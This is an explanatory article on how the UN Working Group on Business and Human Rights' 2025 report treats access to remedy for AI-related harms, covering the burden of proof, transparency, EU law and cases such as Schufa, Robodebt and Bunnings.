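# Access to remedy for AI-related harms in the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights report on AI procurement and deployment

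## What is the report, and what does access to remedy mean in it?

*Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (UN document A/HRC/59/53, 14 May 2025) is a report to the UN Human Rights Council about States and companies that buy and use artificial intelligence (AI) without developing it. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights wrote the report. The group consists of five independent experts whom the Council appoints to promote the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. The report applies those principles to buyers of AI, which could include a welfare agency buying fraud-detection software or a bank buying a credit-scoring system. Part of the report covers remedy, meaning where people can turn when such a system harms them and how the harm should be put right.

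### The Guiding Principles and their third pillar

John Ruggie, then the UN's special representative on business and human rights, proposed the Guiding Principles, and the Human Rights Council endorsed them in June 2011. The Council set up the Working Group in the same resolution, according to *UN Guiding Principles*, an overview by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which tracks companies' human rights records.

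The 31 Guiding Principles are grouped into three pillars. The first is the State's duty to protect people from human rights abuse by others, including companies. The second is the responsibility of companies to respect human rights, chiefly through human rights due diligence, a continuing process of identifying, preventing, mitigating and accounting for harm. The third is access to remedy. The Guiding Principles are not a treaty. The State's duty comes from human rights law that already binds States, while the corporate responsibility is a standard of conduct that companies should meet regardless of what national law requires. The Guiding Principles give no right to sue, so a person who wants to sue a company needs a basis in ordinary law.

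"Remedy" in this framework means both a process (the complaint or lawsuit) and its result, which may be an apology, compensation, restitution (putting the person back where they were), a penalty for the company or a guarantee that the harm will not happen again. If a bank's scoring system wrongly turns down a loan applicant, a full remedy might consist of a new decision by a member of staff, money for the extra interest the applicant paid elsewhere, and a correction to the system.

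The Working Group had discussed access to effective remedy at length in its 2017 *Report of the Working Group on the issue of human rights*, explaining how it relates to access to justice and corporate accountability. These ideas overlap, but a regulator can hold the bank accountable by fining it, and the applicant may still get nothing. The Working Group also proposed that remedy mechanisms should respond to the varied experiences and expectations of rights holders, the people whose rights are at stake.

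Principle 25 requires a State to take appropriate steps to ensure that people have access to an effective remedy when companies abuse their human rights within its territory or jurisdiction. The next five principles describe the routes to a remedy.

Under principle 26, States should ensure that their courts can deal effectively with claims against companies, and should look for ways to lower the barriers to bringing them. Some barriers are legal, such as the way a corporate group spreads liability across its subsidiaries. Others are practical, such as the cost of a lawyer or the lack of a procedure for group claims. The burden of proof, the rule on which side must prove a disputed fact, can also be a barrier.

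Principle 27 of the Guiding Principles adds State-based non-judicial mechanisms, meaning public bodies other than courts, such as data protection authorities, ombudsmen and national human rights institutions. Some mediate between the parties and others issue decisions. They tend to cost the complainant less than going to court, though their powers differ greatly from country to country.

Principles 28 to 30 cover grievance mechanisms outside the State. Under Principle 28, States should consider how to make these easier to reach, and the commentary includes regional and international human rights bodies among them. Under Principle 29, companies should set up or join an operational-level grievance mechanism, which is a complaints process open directly to the people their activities may affect. This lets a company settle problems early, and the pattern of complaints shows where its due diligence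 has missed something. A complaint need not allege a breach of human rights, and a company should not use the process to keep people away from the courts or to sideline trade unions. Under Principle 30, industry bodies and initiatives that bring together companies, civil society and others should have their own grievance mechanism if their codes of conduct draw on human rights standards.

A complaints desk can exist and still be useless, so principle 31 sets eight criteria of effectiveness. The first seven apply to every non-judicial mechanism, public or private:

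- **Legitimate:** the people it serves trust it, and someone answers for its fairness.
- **Accessible:** those people know about it and get help with obstacles such as language, cost or fear of reprisal.
- **Predictable:** the procedure is clear, with a rough timetable and known types of outcome.
- **Equitable:** complainants can get the information, advice and expertise they need to take part on fair terms.
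- **Transparent:** the parties hear how their case is going, and the public can see how the mechanism performs.
- **Rights-compatible:** outcomes accord with internationally recognised human rights.
- **A source of continuous learning:** the operator uses past complaints to prevent new ones.
- **Based on engagement and dialogue:** the company consults the people concerned about the design of the mechanism and seeks agreed solutions.

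The eighth criterion applies only to operational-level mechanisms. A company cannot credibly be the target of a complaint and also impose the outcome, so under the commentary it should seek agreement with the complainant and leave any ruling to an independent third party.

### What the 2025 report covers

The Working Group applies this framework to States and businesses that procure or deploy AI systems they did not design or develop. It uses "procurement" to mean acquiring an AI system and "deployment" to mean making the system operational in a real-world setting. Development is mostly out of scope, although the Working Group notes that human rights duties and responsibilities apply at every stage of a system's life.

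Starting with procurement and deployment makes sense for remedy because the person who loses a benefit or a job usually deals with the deployer (the agency or employer that put the system into use) and may never learn who built it. The drawback is that deployers often know little about how the systems they bought work, and the Working Group itself describes an imbalance of knowledge between States and the private sector. The report involves developers in remedy largely through leverage, a company's ability to change how a business partner behaves. The Working Group writes that companies can use leverage to encourage or require AI providers to provide remediation or cooperate with it.

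A second limit is that the report is predominantly about "narrow AI", systems that perform specific tasks or work within a set domain. This has become more of a problem because deployers now widely buy general-purpose models, each of which can answer customers, summarise case files and write code. The report hardly covers these models, although its definition of AI, borrowed from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), is broad enough to include systems producing "content". It mentions generative AI only in two footnotes, which link to a UN taxonomy of the harms it can cause, and chatbots only once, in a passage about letting customers know that they are dealing with an automated system.

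A credit-scoring tool has one purpose, so an applicant with a complaint can at least ask whether it served that purpose fairly. But staff may use a general-purpose model in ways that nobody assessed when it was bought, and the developer may change the model afterwards. This makes it harder to tell people in advance that a system will affect them, as the Working Group wants, and to work out whose mistake caused the harm. The wording of the remedy recommendations does not exclude general-purpose models, but the report does not discuss how to apply the recommendations to them.

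The Working Group drew on written submissions from over 75 States, businesses, civil society organisations and academics. It also interviewed experts and held consultations, some open to all and some for particular regions or for groups such as trade unions. This evidence is useful for identifying the obstacles people face and what a few governments and companies have tried, but it cannot show how common those obstacles are. The report includes no figures on how many people complain about AI systems or how many of them obtain redress.

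### Where remedy appears, and the argument

One of the Working Group's four stated objectives was to consider which remedy mechanisms exist for people affected by the procurement and deployment of AI, and how to strengthen them. Only five of the report's 50 analytical paragraphs deal with remedy, compared with 25 on the State's duty and 20 on business responsibility. One conclusion and five recommendations also address remedy.

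| Paragraph | Matter |
|---|---|
| 56 | Lack of transparency as a key obstacle; notice before and after deployment |
| 57 | The difficulty of documenting and quantifying harm; the burden of proof; complaint mechanisms short of resources and enforcement powers |
| 58 | The need for technical expertise and for attention to groups at greater risk |
| 59 | Court rulings on AI and human rights |
| 60 | Grievance mechanisms outside the State, chiefly those of companies |
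| 63 | Conclusion: an urgent need for transparency, and for integrated remedy processes with adequate enforcement |
| 65(l) | States should create means to notify individuals and provide clear protocols for redress |
| 65(m) | States should ensure that remedy mechanisms have adequate resources and enforcement |
| 65(o) | States should shift the burden of proof to businesses and public authorities |
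| 66(j) | Businesses should give affected people information they can understand, and ask for consent before deployment |
| 66(k) | Businesses should establish or join operational-level grievance mechanisms |

Elsewhere, in its pages on business, the Working Group reports that it repeatedly heard support for letting people request human review of AI decisions, and it suggests grievance mechanisms for algorithms that set prices. It also recommends that civil society and academia support people who seek remedies.

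The Working Group argues that people cannot complain about a system they do not know exists, so remedy has to begin with notice and with information that a layperson can follow. Even people who know about a system may be unable to document or quantify its effects on them, and the Working Group would therefore place the burden of proof on businesses and public authorities. Existing remedy mechanisms often lack money, enforcement powers and technical knowledge. The Working Group wants States to strengthen them, especially for groups that AI harms disproportionately. Courts have begun to consider human rights concerns about AI, but the case law is still at an early stage. Companies should run or join grievance mechanisms that can deal with problems early and directly, and they can adapt the ones they already have.

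The report's discussion of remedy closely follows the third pillar of the Guiding Principles, covering State mechanisms in paragraphs 57 to 59 and non-State ones in paragraph 60. Principle 29 says that companies "should" establish or participate in grievance mechanisms, but the Working Group uses firmer language, writing that they "must" do so to be in line with the Guiding Principles. The report is less detailed on what makes a mechanism "effective". It doesn't go through the eight criteria of principle 31, so a company that wants to know whether its complaints process is good enough for AI has to work that out from the Guiding Principles. The five paragraphs on remedy deal almost entirely with process and don't name any form of redress, such as compensation or a corrected decision.

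### Who was responsible for it

The report has no named individual author and presents the views of the Working Group as a whole. Lyra Jakulevičienė, the Working Group's Chair, presented it to the Human Rights Council on 19 June 2025, according to GCHRAGD's summary of the session, *Interactive Dialogue with the Working Group on the Issue of Human Rights* (2025). In a UN press release on ReliefWeb, *Procurement and deployment of artificial intelligence must be aligned with human rights*, she called for urgent global cooperation to "ensure access to remedy for any AI-related human rights abuses".

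Pichamon Yeophantong, a political scientist at Deakin University according to the OECD's *Pichamon Yeophantong*, was a member of the group at the time but not its Chair. Yeophantong became Chair after the presentation and held the post by November 2025. Damilola Olawuyi then succeeded Yeophantong. Olawuyi was still Vice-Chairperson at the group's annual forum in November 2025, according to *UN Forum* (2025), a blog report, but was Chairperson by 15 June 2026, according to Funke (2026), *Olawuyi Calls For Sustainable Supply Chains*. Yeophantong stayed on as a member, and the UN Human Rights Council programme for June 2026 lists all five members: Fernanda Hopenhaym, Jakulevičienė, Robert McCorquodale, Olawuyi and Yeophantong.

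An earlier term as Chair makes these dates easy to confuse. Yeophantong became Vice-Chairperson on 1 July 2022, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's list of members. The Guardian Nigeria later reported that Olawuyi had taken over as Chair on 1 July from the group's Asia-Pacific member, almost certainly Yeophantong. This happened by July 2024, well before the AI report.

The Working Group is now preparing a separate report on remedy for "legacy" human rights harms, due at the Council's 65th session. Amnesty International's *Closing Remedy and Accountability Gaps in Business* (2026) offers case studies for that report on the chemical industry in India and oil pollution in the Niger Delta.

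## Why is it hard for people harmed by AI to prove a claim?

In most legal systems, the person who brings a claim has to prove it. Someone who sues a bank over a refused loan would normally have to show that the bank acted unlawfully, that she suffered a loss, and that the unlawful act caused it. AI makes this harder because the bank or the company that built its scoring system holds the evidence, and the applicant may not even know that the bank used such a system.

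### Finding out that AI played a part

A bank's refusal letter can look the same whether a clerk or a scoring system made the decision. This is why the Working Group wants States to notify people both before deployment and when a system affects their rights. Advance notice lets people object, ask questions or keep records. An applicant who is notified at the time of the decision learns that software played a part in it, which she needs to know before deciding whether to complain. The Working Group doesn't say what either notice should contain, so a line on the bank's website about "automated tools" might count as advance notice while giving applicants almost no information.

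The Working Group gives Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making as an example and describes it as requiring notice to workers, which is only partly right. The directive binds federal institutions. Clause 6.2.1, as worded in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive*, requires them to give notice "through all service delivery channels in use" that an automated system will make all or part of a decision. Most of the people who use those channels are members of the public. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists permits, benefits, entry to Canada and appointments to the public service as examples of the decisions the directive covers.

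The directive does cover federal employees. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the changes extended it to internal services such as hiring, performance management and security screening. But it does nothing for employees of private companies, and it gives federal employees notice of a particular kind of decision, which is narrower than notice that their employer has deployed AI. Another part of the directive would have supported the argument better. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires institutions to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and release the results before they put a system into production.

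The Working Group also cites the commentary to guiding principle 22 for the statement that remedy relies on transparency. That point isn't in the commentary, though the argument for notice holds without the citation. Principle 22, reprinted in Global NAPs' *Guiding Principle 22*, concerns companies that find they have caused or contributed to harm, and according to the commentary they should engage actively in putting it right. The commentary refers to the criteria in principle 31, but transparency there is about how a complaints process runs. Principle 21 would have been a better source because, under it, companies should provide enough information for others to judge how they responded to an impact.

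Public registers are the other answer to this problem. The Netherlands set up an Algorithm Register for government bodies in 2022, after the controversy over SyRI, a tool for detecting welfare fraud. The Working Group lists Estonia, Germany, the United Kingdom, Amsterdam and Helsinki among the places that have or are creating mandatory public-sector registers. It wants States to also require registration of systems that private entities deploy, though it names no country that already does so. It also criticises the EU AI Act for exempting law enforcement and migration authorities from publishing their use of high-risk systems in an open database.

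A register shows that an agency owns a system, but usually not whether the agency used it on a particular person at a particular time. IT for Change's *Response to Call for Inputs*, a submission to the Working Group from several civil society organisations, points out that Amsterdam and Helsinki designed their registers for critical audiences such as civil society, while France has used plain-language audiovisual explanations for the public. Registers may therefore help individuals mostly indirectly, when a journalist or campaign group finds a problem and publicises it.

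### Seeing how the system decided

Once the applicant knows about the scoring system, she needs to find out why it gave her a low score. The bank may not be able to tell her, and the developer may refuse, claiming that its method is a trade secret. The Working Group recommends giving people information they can access and understand, and suggests that buyers use procurement to get it. A buyer could require documentation that helps explain the system, or a software bill of materials, which lists the system's components. Algorithmic transparency should take precedence over intellectual property and trade secret claims, especially where the risk to human rights is high.

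That wording is close to a passage in IT for Change's submission, but IT for Change wanted States to establish a right to information. The Working Group puts the idea in a paragraph about companies' leverage over their suppliers and doesn't repeat it in the recommendations. This is much weaker than a right to information, because a bank that negotiates access to the developer's documentation has a contractual right to see it, but the applicant, who is not a party to the contract, does not. The idea is also in some tension with principle 21, which says that companies' communications should not endanger legitimate commercial confidentiality.

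Courts have gone further than this, at least in Europe. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when an automated process alone makes a decision with serious effects on them. In *Schufa* (C-634/21), which the EU's Court of Justice decided in December 2023, a lender had turned down an applicant after receiving a poor score from Schufa, a German credit agency. Schufa disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the weight it gave to each factor. It argued that the lender had made the decision, so the duty to explain an automated decision did not apply to Schufa. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise the duty to explain would fall on the lender, which does not have the information, and the agency could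 withhold it.

In February 2025, the same court ruled on what an explanation must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. It might be enough to show how far a change in her data would have changed the result, for instance that she would have passed with one more year at the same address, but a complex formula alone would not meet the requirement.

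The Court ruled that a company that wants to keep a trade secret from a customer must give the information to the regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest against the customer's and decides what she may see. National law may not replace this case-by-case decision with a rule that always protects the secret. This approach is more workable than a rule that always requires disclosure. The Working Group's report doesn't cite the judgment, which came out over two months earlier.

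*Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), from June 2022, concerned police screening of air passengers. EU law let authorities compare passengers' data with criteria fixed in advance, and the Court held that this ruled out self-learning systems that change the criteria without human review. It reasoned that if nobody can tell why a program flagged a passenger, the passenger may lose the right to an effective judicial remedy. Authorities need not reveal the criteria at the administrative stage, but they must explain enough for the passenger to decide whether to go to court. In court, the judge must be able to examine the criteria and how the program works, and so must the passenger, unless State security is at risk. This ruling bears more directly on remedy than the others because the Court treated opacity as a possible reason not to use a system at all.

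In June 2023, a New Jersey appeal court ordered prosecutors in *State v. Arteaga*, a robbery case, to give the defence information about a facial recognition search, including the system's error rates. The search had produced Francisco Arteaga as a possible match, and witnesses then picked out his photograph. The defence needed the information to test how reliable the match was. Prosecutors must prove guilt and disclose evidence that could help the accused. Those duties don't apply when someone sues a shop over a false match, so the case is less useful to civil claimants than the Working Group's citation of it might suggest.

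Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation of decisions that a deployer bases on the output of most high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which includes tools for credit scoring, recruitment and welfare. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, the deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies even when a human made the final decision, while the GDPR right often doesn't.

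The right to an explanation under Article 86 of the EU AI Act formally applies from 2 August 2026, but when it takes practical effect is less clear. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone the main rules on Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. These include the rule that classifies a system as high-risk, so a deployer could argue that the right has no practical effect until then. The deployer's duty to tell people that a high-risk system is assessing them is also postponed. For over a year, people may therefore have a right to an explanation without the Act requiring anyone to tell them that they are being assessed by such a system.

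### Documenting and quantifying the harm

The Working Group says little about why harm from AI is hard to document and quantify. Part of the reason is that much of it consists of things that didn't happen. A job applicant rejected by a filter can't know whether she would otherwise have got the interview, let alone the job. A shopper who pays €2 more because of a pricing algorithm has lost too little to justify a lawsuit, even if a million others have lost the same amount.

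Discrimination is even harder to prove because it usually shows up only across many cases. One applicant's file may look ordinary, and the pattern appears only when someone compares it with thousands of others, which only the deployer or developer has. Sometimes nobody has checked for discrimination. The Working Group heard in its consultations that businesses struggle to understand how their use of AI could affect human rights. A disclosure order is of limited use when the company never tested the system and has no results to disclose.

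### Finding who is responsible

A claimant with good evidence of harm must still identify who is responsible. The Working Group warns that long and complex AI supply chains make this unclear, citing the Spanish football league, LaLiga, as an example. Spain's data protection authority fined the league €1 million on 20 December 2024, according to Enforcement Tracker's *LIGA NACIONAL DE FÚTBOL PROFESIONAL*. The league had introduced biometric access controls at stadiums without first carrying out a data protection impact assessment, which the GDPR requires for high-risk uses of personal data.

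According to Biometric Update's *LaLiga disputes €1M fine from AEPD over stadium biometrics*, the league argued that a State body, the Anti-Violence Commission, had recommended the system, that the clubs ran it, and that the league processed no biometric data and so had nothing to assess. It challenged the fine in court. The regulator separately fined Osasuna, the first LaLiga club to use biometric entry, €200,000.

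The regulator, the AEPD, has maintained that an official request doesn't remove the need for an assessment. In a legal opinion on the commission's plans, it wrote that a proportionality analysis and an impact assessment had to come before any biometric measure. In a separate warning to LaLiga about a 2023 facial recognition tender, it stressed that the controller (whoever decides why and how to use the data) must seriously evaluate the risks.

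The case illustrates blame-shifting well, though the league blamed the State and its own clubs rather than a developer. A regulator brought the case, and the missing assessment was itself the offence. Nobody had to prove that any fan had been harmed, and the fine gave fans no redress.

*El reconocimiento facial 'made in Spain' que España veta en sus estadios* (Carrascón, 2026) reports that software from the Barcelona company Herta Security scans about 25 faces a second at the Centenario stadium in Montevideo, Uruguay. It compares them with a watch list held by the interior ministry, the police, the football association and the clubs. Herta, the developer, made a similar defence, telling the reporters that it only supplied the software and neither operated the system nor defined the watch lists. This may well be true. But a fan whom police turned away by mistake would have to work out whether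 the software had misread his face or someone had wrongly put him on the list, without being able to see the software or the list.

The Guiding Principles expect a company to provide remedy if it caused or contributed to the harm, but not if it is only linked to the harm through a business partner, so each company has a reason to describe itself as only linked. The GDPR has a better rule for cases where several organisations take part in the same data processing and share responsibility for the damage. The victim can recover the full amount from any of them, and they divide the cost afterwards. This rule doesn't cover a developer that sells software but never handles the data.

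### What would it mean to shift the burden of proof?

In recommendation 65(o), the Working Group tells States to "shift the burden of proof to businesses and public authorities regarding AI-related harms". This is its most far-reaching proposal on remedy. Under Principle 26, as it appears in Shift's *Pillar 3*, States are only asked to consider ways to reduce barriers to the courts, and IT for Change had asked them to "ease" the burden of proof. The Working Group cites one source in support, a 2020 report on business and human rights in general by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights.

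The recommendation could mean several things. Suppose a bank's scoring system turns down an applicant from an ethnic minority, and she pays €2,000 more to borrow elsewhere. She suspects the system penalises her neighbourhood, where most residents belong to the same minority.

Under a **duty to disclose evidence**, if she shows the court that her claim is plausible, the court orders the bank to hand over her data, her score and its refusal rates by neighbourhood. She still has to prove discrimination. If the records are incomplete, or the experts disagree and the evidence is evenly balanced, she loses.

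A **rebuttable presumption** helps her more. She has to prove a starting fact, such as that the bank refuses people from her neighbourhood twice as often as people elsewhere with similar incomes and debts. The court then presumes discrimination, and the bank loses unless it proves otherwise, perhaps by showing that it would have rejected her for a recent default wherever she lived. EU equality law has worked roughly like this for over two decades. But she may need the bank's records to prove the starting fact, so a presumption without a disclosure duty could help her very little.

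With **full reversal**, she only has to show that the system assessed her and the bank refused the loan. The bank then has to prove that it did not discriminate, and it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

65(o) is closest to full reversal because it sets no starting fact for the claimant to prove, but it leaves unclear which parts of a claim the shift in the burden of proof covers. The Working Group offers the shift as a response to the difficulty of documenting and quantifying harm, but it would probably help least there. The applicant has the papers for her second loan and the bank does not, so a sensible court would still ask her to prove the €2,000. The shift would help her more in showing that the system was at fault and that the fault led to the refusal.

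The sources also differ on who should carry the burden of proof. The written recommendation names businesses and public authorities, which in a report about procurement and deployment mainly means deployers. According to GCHRAGD's summary of the presentation to the Human Rights Council, the Chair called for a shift "to AI providers", a term that in EU law means developers. The written version counts as the Working Group's recommendation, and the summary is not a transcript, so its wording may be imprecise. The difference matters because deployers and developers hold different information. When a bank refuses a loan based on a credit score, the bank knows why it refused, but the developer knows how the score works.

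### Two EU attempts

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in September 2022, would have let courts order providers and users of high-risk systems to disclose evidence, and presume a breach of duty if they refused. If a claimant showed that the defendant was at fault, that the fault had probably influenced the system's output, and that the output led to the damage, the court could have presumed that the fault caused the output. The defendant could have rebutted this presumption. The Commission did not propose fully reversing the burden of proof because it thought that might expose companies to too much liability and slow the use of AI.

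IT for Change cited this proposal as a model. But the Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. The Working Group's report, published three months after the announcement, doesn't mention the proposal, although even this milder scheme had failed to win enough support.

The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) did become law. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to do so, if the product did not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical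 complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that the victim did not use professionally. It does not cover discrimination, breaches of privacy or purely economic loss on their own. A patient injured by faulty diagnostic software could use it, but the loan applicant or someone who wrongly lost a welfare payment could not. Deployers are normally not liable under the directive unless they have substantially modified the product.

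The directive is in force, but member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. It applies only to products that reach the market or enter service after that date, so the 1985 rules will govern claims over older systems for years.

### The case against reversal

Reversing the burden of proof may require deployers to prove something they can't. The Working Group describes small and medium-sized companies as lacking the expertise to understand the AI they buy. A small employer that treated an applicant fairly could still lose a discrimination case because the developer of its off-the-shelf recruitment tool wouldn't explain how the tool works. Companies might settle weak claims to avoid the cost of experts, or go back to human decisions that are no fairer and leave fewer records. One could also ask why discrimination should be easier to prove when it comes from an algorithm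 rather than a manager.

The reply is that someone has to bear the risk when nobody can explain a decision, and the deployer is better placed to do so than the person it turned down. The deployer chose the system, and it can keep logs, test the results, buy insurance, and refuse to buy from a developer that won't promise to help in a dispute. If the claimant bears the risk, a company that keeps poor records is better off in court than one that keeps good ones.

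This reply is strong when applied to a bank or a government agency, but weaker when applied to a business with ten employees and no bargaining power. It also supports a rebuttable presumption about as well as it supports fully reversing the burden of proof, and a presumption would filter out unfounded claims. For the small business, a duty on developers to disclose evidence would probably matter more than either, because without it the employer in the recruitment case has almost as little information as the applicant.

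## What redress can courts and public complaint bodies give?

The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights says courts are "increasingly recognizing human rights-related concerns of AI deployment", and its footnotes cite ten court cases and two regulators' decisions in support. But a court can recognise a concern without giving anyone redress, and the results of these twelve decisions differed widely for the people affected.

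| Decision | Technology | Who won | What the people affected got | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Schufa* (EU Court of Justice, 2023) | Automated credit scoring | The applicant, on the point of law | A ruling on data protection law; no money | Returned to the German court |
| *Prygodicz* (Federal Court of Australia) | Simple automation | Nobody; the parties settled | A$112 million, including legal costs | Government agreed to pay A$475 million more in 2025 |
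| *e-kasa* (Slovak Constitutional Court, 2021) | Automated risk profiling by the tax authority | Members of parliament who challenged the law | Parts of the law struck down; no money | Final |
| *Ligue des droits humains* (EU Court of Justice, 2022) | Automated screening of air passengers | The campaign group, in part | A narrower reading of the law; no money | Returned to the Belgian court |
| *Big Brother Watch* (European Court of Human Rights, 2021) | Bulk interception | The applicants, mostly | Legal costs only | Final |
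| *Roman Zakharov* (European Court of Human Rights, 2015) | Phone interception | The applicant | Legal costs only | Final |
| *Glukhin* (European Court of Human Rights, 2023) | Facial recognition | The applicant | €9,800 in damages | Russia no longer carries out the court's judgments |
| *Privacy International* (EU Court of Justice, 2020) | Bulk collection of communications data | The campaign group, on the main point | A ruling on EU law; no money | Returned to the UK tribunal |
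| *Arteaga* (New Jersey appeal court, 2023) | Facial recognition | The defendant | Information for his defence | Returned to the trial court |
| *José Alvear Restrepo Lawyers' Collective* (Inter-American Court of Human Rights, 2023) | Surveillance by intelligence agencies | The lawyers | Compensation and access to files | Final |
| Bunnings (Australian Privacy Commissioner, 2024) | Facial recognition | The Commissioner | No money | Tribunal partly overturned it in 2026 |
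| Amazon France Logistique (French data protection authority, 2023) | Scanners that tracked workers | The regulator | No money; the fine went to the State | Court cut the fine from €32 million to €15 million in 2025 |

Only three of the twelve cases clearly involved AI, and all three concerned facial recognition. The Slovak, *Schufa* and *Ligue des droits humains* rulings dealt with automated assessments of people or businesses, so they matter for AI whatever technology was used. Four cases concerned surveillance, but AI was not at issue. Rules on interception limit what data a State may feed into an AI system, but these four cases, one of which dates from 2015, are weak evidence of a trend in rulings on AI.

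Most people who sued won something, but only three of the ten court cases led to compensation, and only one of those, *Glukhin*, involved AI. Moscow police used facial recognition to trace Nikolay Glukhin, who had ridden the metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that police had used the technology even though he had no direct proof, partly because Russian law didn't require them to record its use. The court awarded him €9,800, but he has probably never received it because Russia had left the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation the court belongs to, in 2022.

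Most of the other rulings changed or clarified the law. This may help far more people than a single payment would, but someone who lost money because of a credit score still has to bring another case to get it back. The footnotes omit two stronger examples, both 2020 rulings that awarded no damages. A court in The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI, the Dutch welfare fraud tool, violated the right to privacy, and the English Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully.

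Some of the citations are also unreliable. For *Privacy International*, the Working Group cites an adviser's opinion from January 2020 instead of the judgment that followed in October. It names the Slovak case "Z.z", the abbreviation for Slovakia's official collection of laws, and gives the ruling's number in that collection as the case number.

### What happened to the two regulators' decisions

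Both regulators' decisions were weakened after the companies challenged them. Bunnings, an Australian hardware chain, scanned shoppers' faces in 62 stores between 2018 and 2021 and compared them with a database of people it considered high-risk. The Privacy Commissioner found in 2024 that this broke privacy law. On 4 February 2026 the Administrative Review Tribunal ruled that Bunnings could scan faces without consent because it had evidence of repeated violence and serious theft, according to Gadens' *Facial recognition technology on trial*.

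The tribunal upheld other findings, namely that Bunnings had not properly notified its customers and lacked appropriate policies for the system, according to the *Privacy Commissioner statement on Administrative Review Tribunal's Bunnings decision*, published by the Commissioner's office (OAIC). The Commissioner did not appeal, and told retailers to treat the ruling as a case study "rather than a green light". Bunnings plans to resume using facial recognition in early 2027, first in South Australia, according to iTnews' *Bunnings to deploy facial recognition from early 2027*. The shoppers won a right to clearer notice, which is of limited use to people who need to shop there but don't want their faces scanned.

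Amazon's French warehouses gave workers scanners that recorded their tasks. The data protection authority, the CNIL, fined Amazon €32 million, objecting to indicators that measured inactivity and scanning speed and to Amazon keeping all the data, according to Brussels Signal's *French regulator hammers Amazon with €32 million fine over ‘intrusive staff surveillance’* (2024). The fine came four years after workers' complaints and the first inspections, according to Vie publique's *Surveillance des salariés* (2024). In December 2025, France's highest administrative court found some of the real-time tracking lawful and cut the fine by more than half, according to PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring*. The Working Group could not have known about either outcome in May 2025, but both decisions are now weaker examples than they were then.

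### Robodebt

*Prygodicz* was a class action against the Australian government over the scheme known as Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover supposed welfare overpayments. Of the twelve cases, it involved by far the most money and some of the simplest technology.

Australia's welfare agency, Centrelink, bases each fortnight's benefit on what the person earned in that fortnight. The Robodebt system took a person's yearly earnings from tax records, spread them evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with the earnings the person had reported. Suppose a student earns A$26,000 in six months of full-time work, then has no income for six months and claims benefits. Averaging gives her earnings of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she truthfully reported no income, so the system calculates that Centrelink overpaid her. People had to disprove such debts, often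 with payslips several years old.

Some people got individual debts overturned. In 2017 a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, Terry Carney, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government didn't appeal, and it kept using the method on everyone else. It didn't concede that a debt calculated this way had no legal basis until November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato.

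Justice Bernard Murphy approved the class action settlement in June 2021. The government had claimed at least A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It had begun refunding the money in 2020. Under the settlement, it paid a further A$112 million, which included the lawyers' costs and roughly represented interest. That is less than A$300 for each person who had paid. The government did not admit liability, so the court never decided whether it had been negligent.

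A royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel witnesses to testify, reported in July 2023 that before the scheme began, officials had received legal advice against averaging. The claimants' lawyers used the new evidence to try to reopen the settlement. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, more than four times the original sum, subject to court approval.

The Working Group cites the case as file VID 1252 of 2021, with a judgment on 23 March 2022, but the file number is VID 1252 of 2019 and the judgment approving the settlement is dated 11 June 2021. The citation also does not indicate that the case ended in a settlement, or that it was about arithmetic rather than AI.

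The claimants had an advantage that people harmed by AI may not have. The same formula, which anyone could check with a calculator, had produced all their debts, so the court could consider for the whole group at once whether averaging was lawful. If a machine-learning system had scored each person on hundreds of factors, the claimants would have found it much harder to show that they had all suffered the same wrong.

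### Regulators, ombudsmen and human rights institutions

The Working Group says that remedy mechanisms lack resources and enforcement powers, but it gives no figures on budgets, staff or waiting times. Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how the problem can arise. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated the scheme in 2017 and recommended improvements, such as clearer letters, without settling whether income averaging was lawful. The royal commission later found that the departments involved had misled the Ombudsman. Ombudsmen can usually only recommend a remedy, even when they establish the facts.

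Existing human rights institutions could set up specialised digital rights units with the expertise and resources to handle complaints about AI. The Working Group reports that a few States have begun to do this, though it doesn't include this in its recommendations. Its only example is the Netherlands, but the footnote links to a department of the Dutch data protection authority that coordinates the supervision of algorithms, and to the government's internal audit service. Neither is part of a human rights institution or exists mainly to resolve individual complaints.

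The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights would have been a better example. In 2022 it considered a complaint from Robin Pocornie, a Black student who said her university's exam software had trouble detecting her face, and found enough evidence to presume discrimination. In 2023 it concluded that the university had rebutted the presumption but had discriminated by handling her complaint carelessly. The institute's rulings are not binding, but Pocornie got a technical investigation of the software without paying for a lawsuit, which is roughly what the Working Group wants these bodies to offer.

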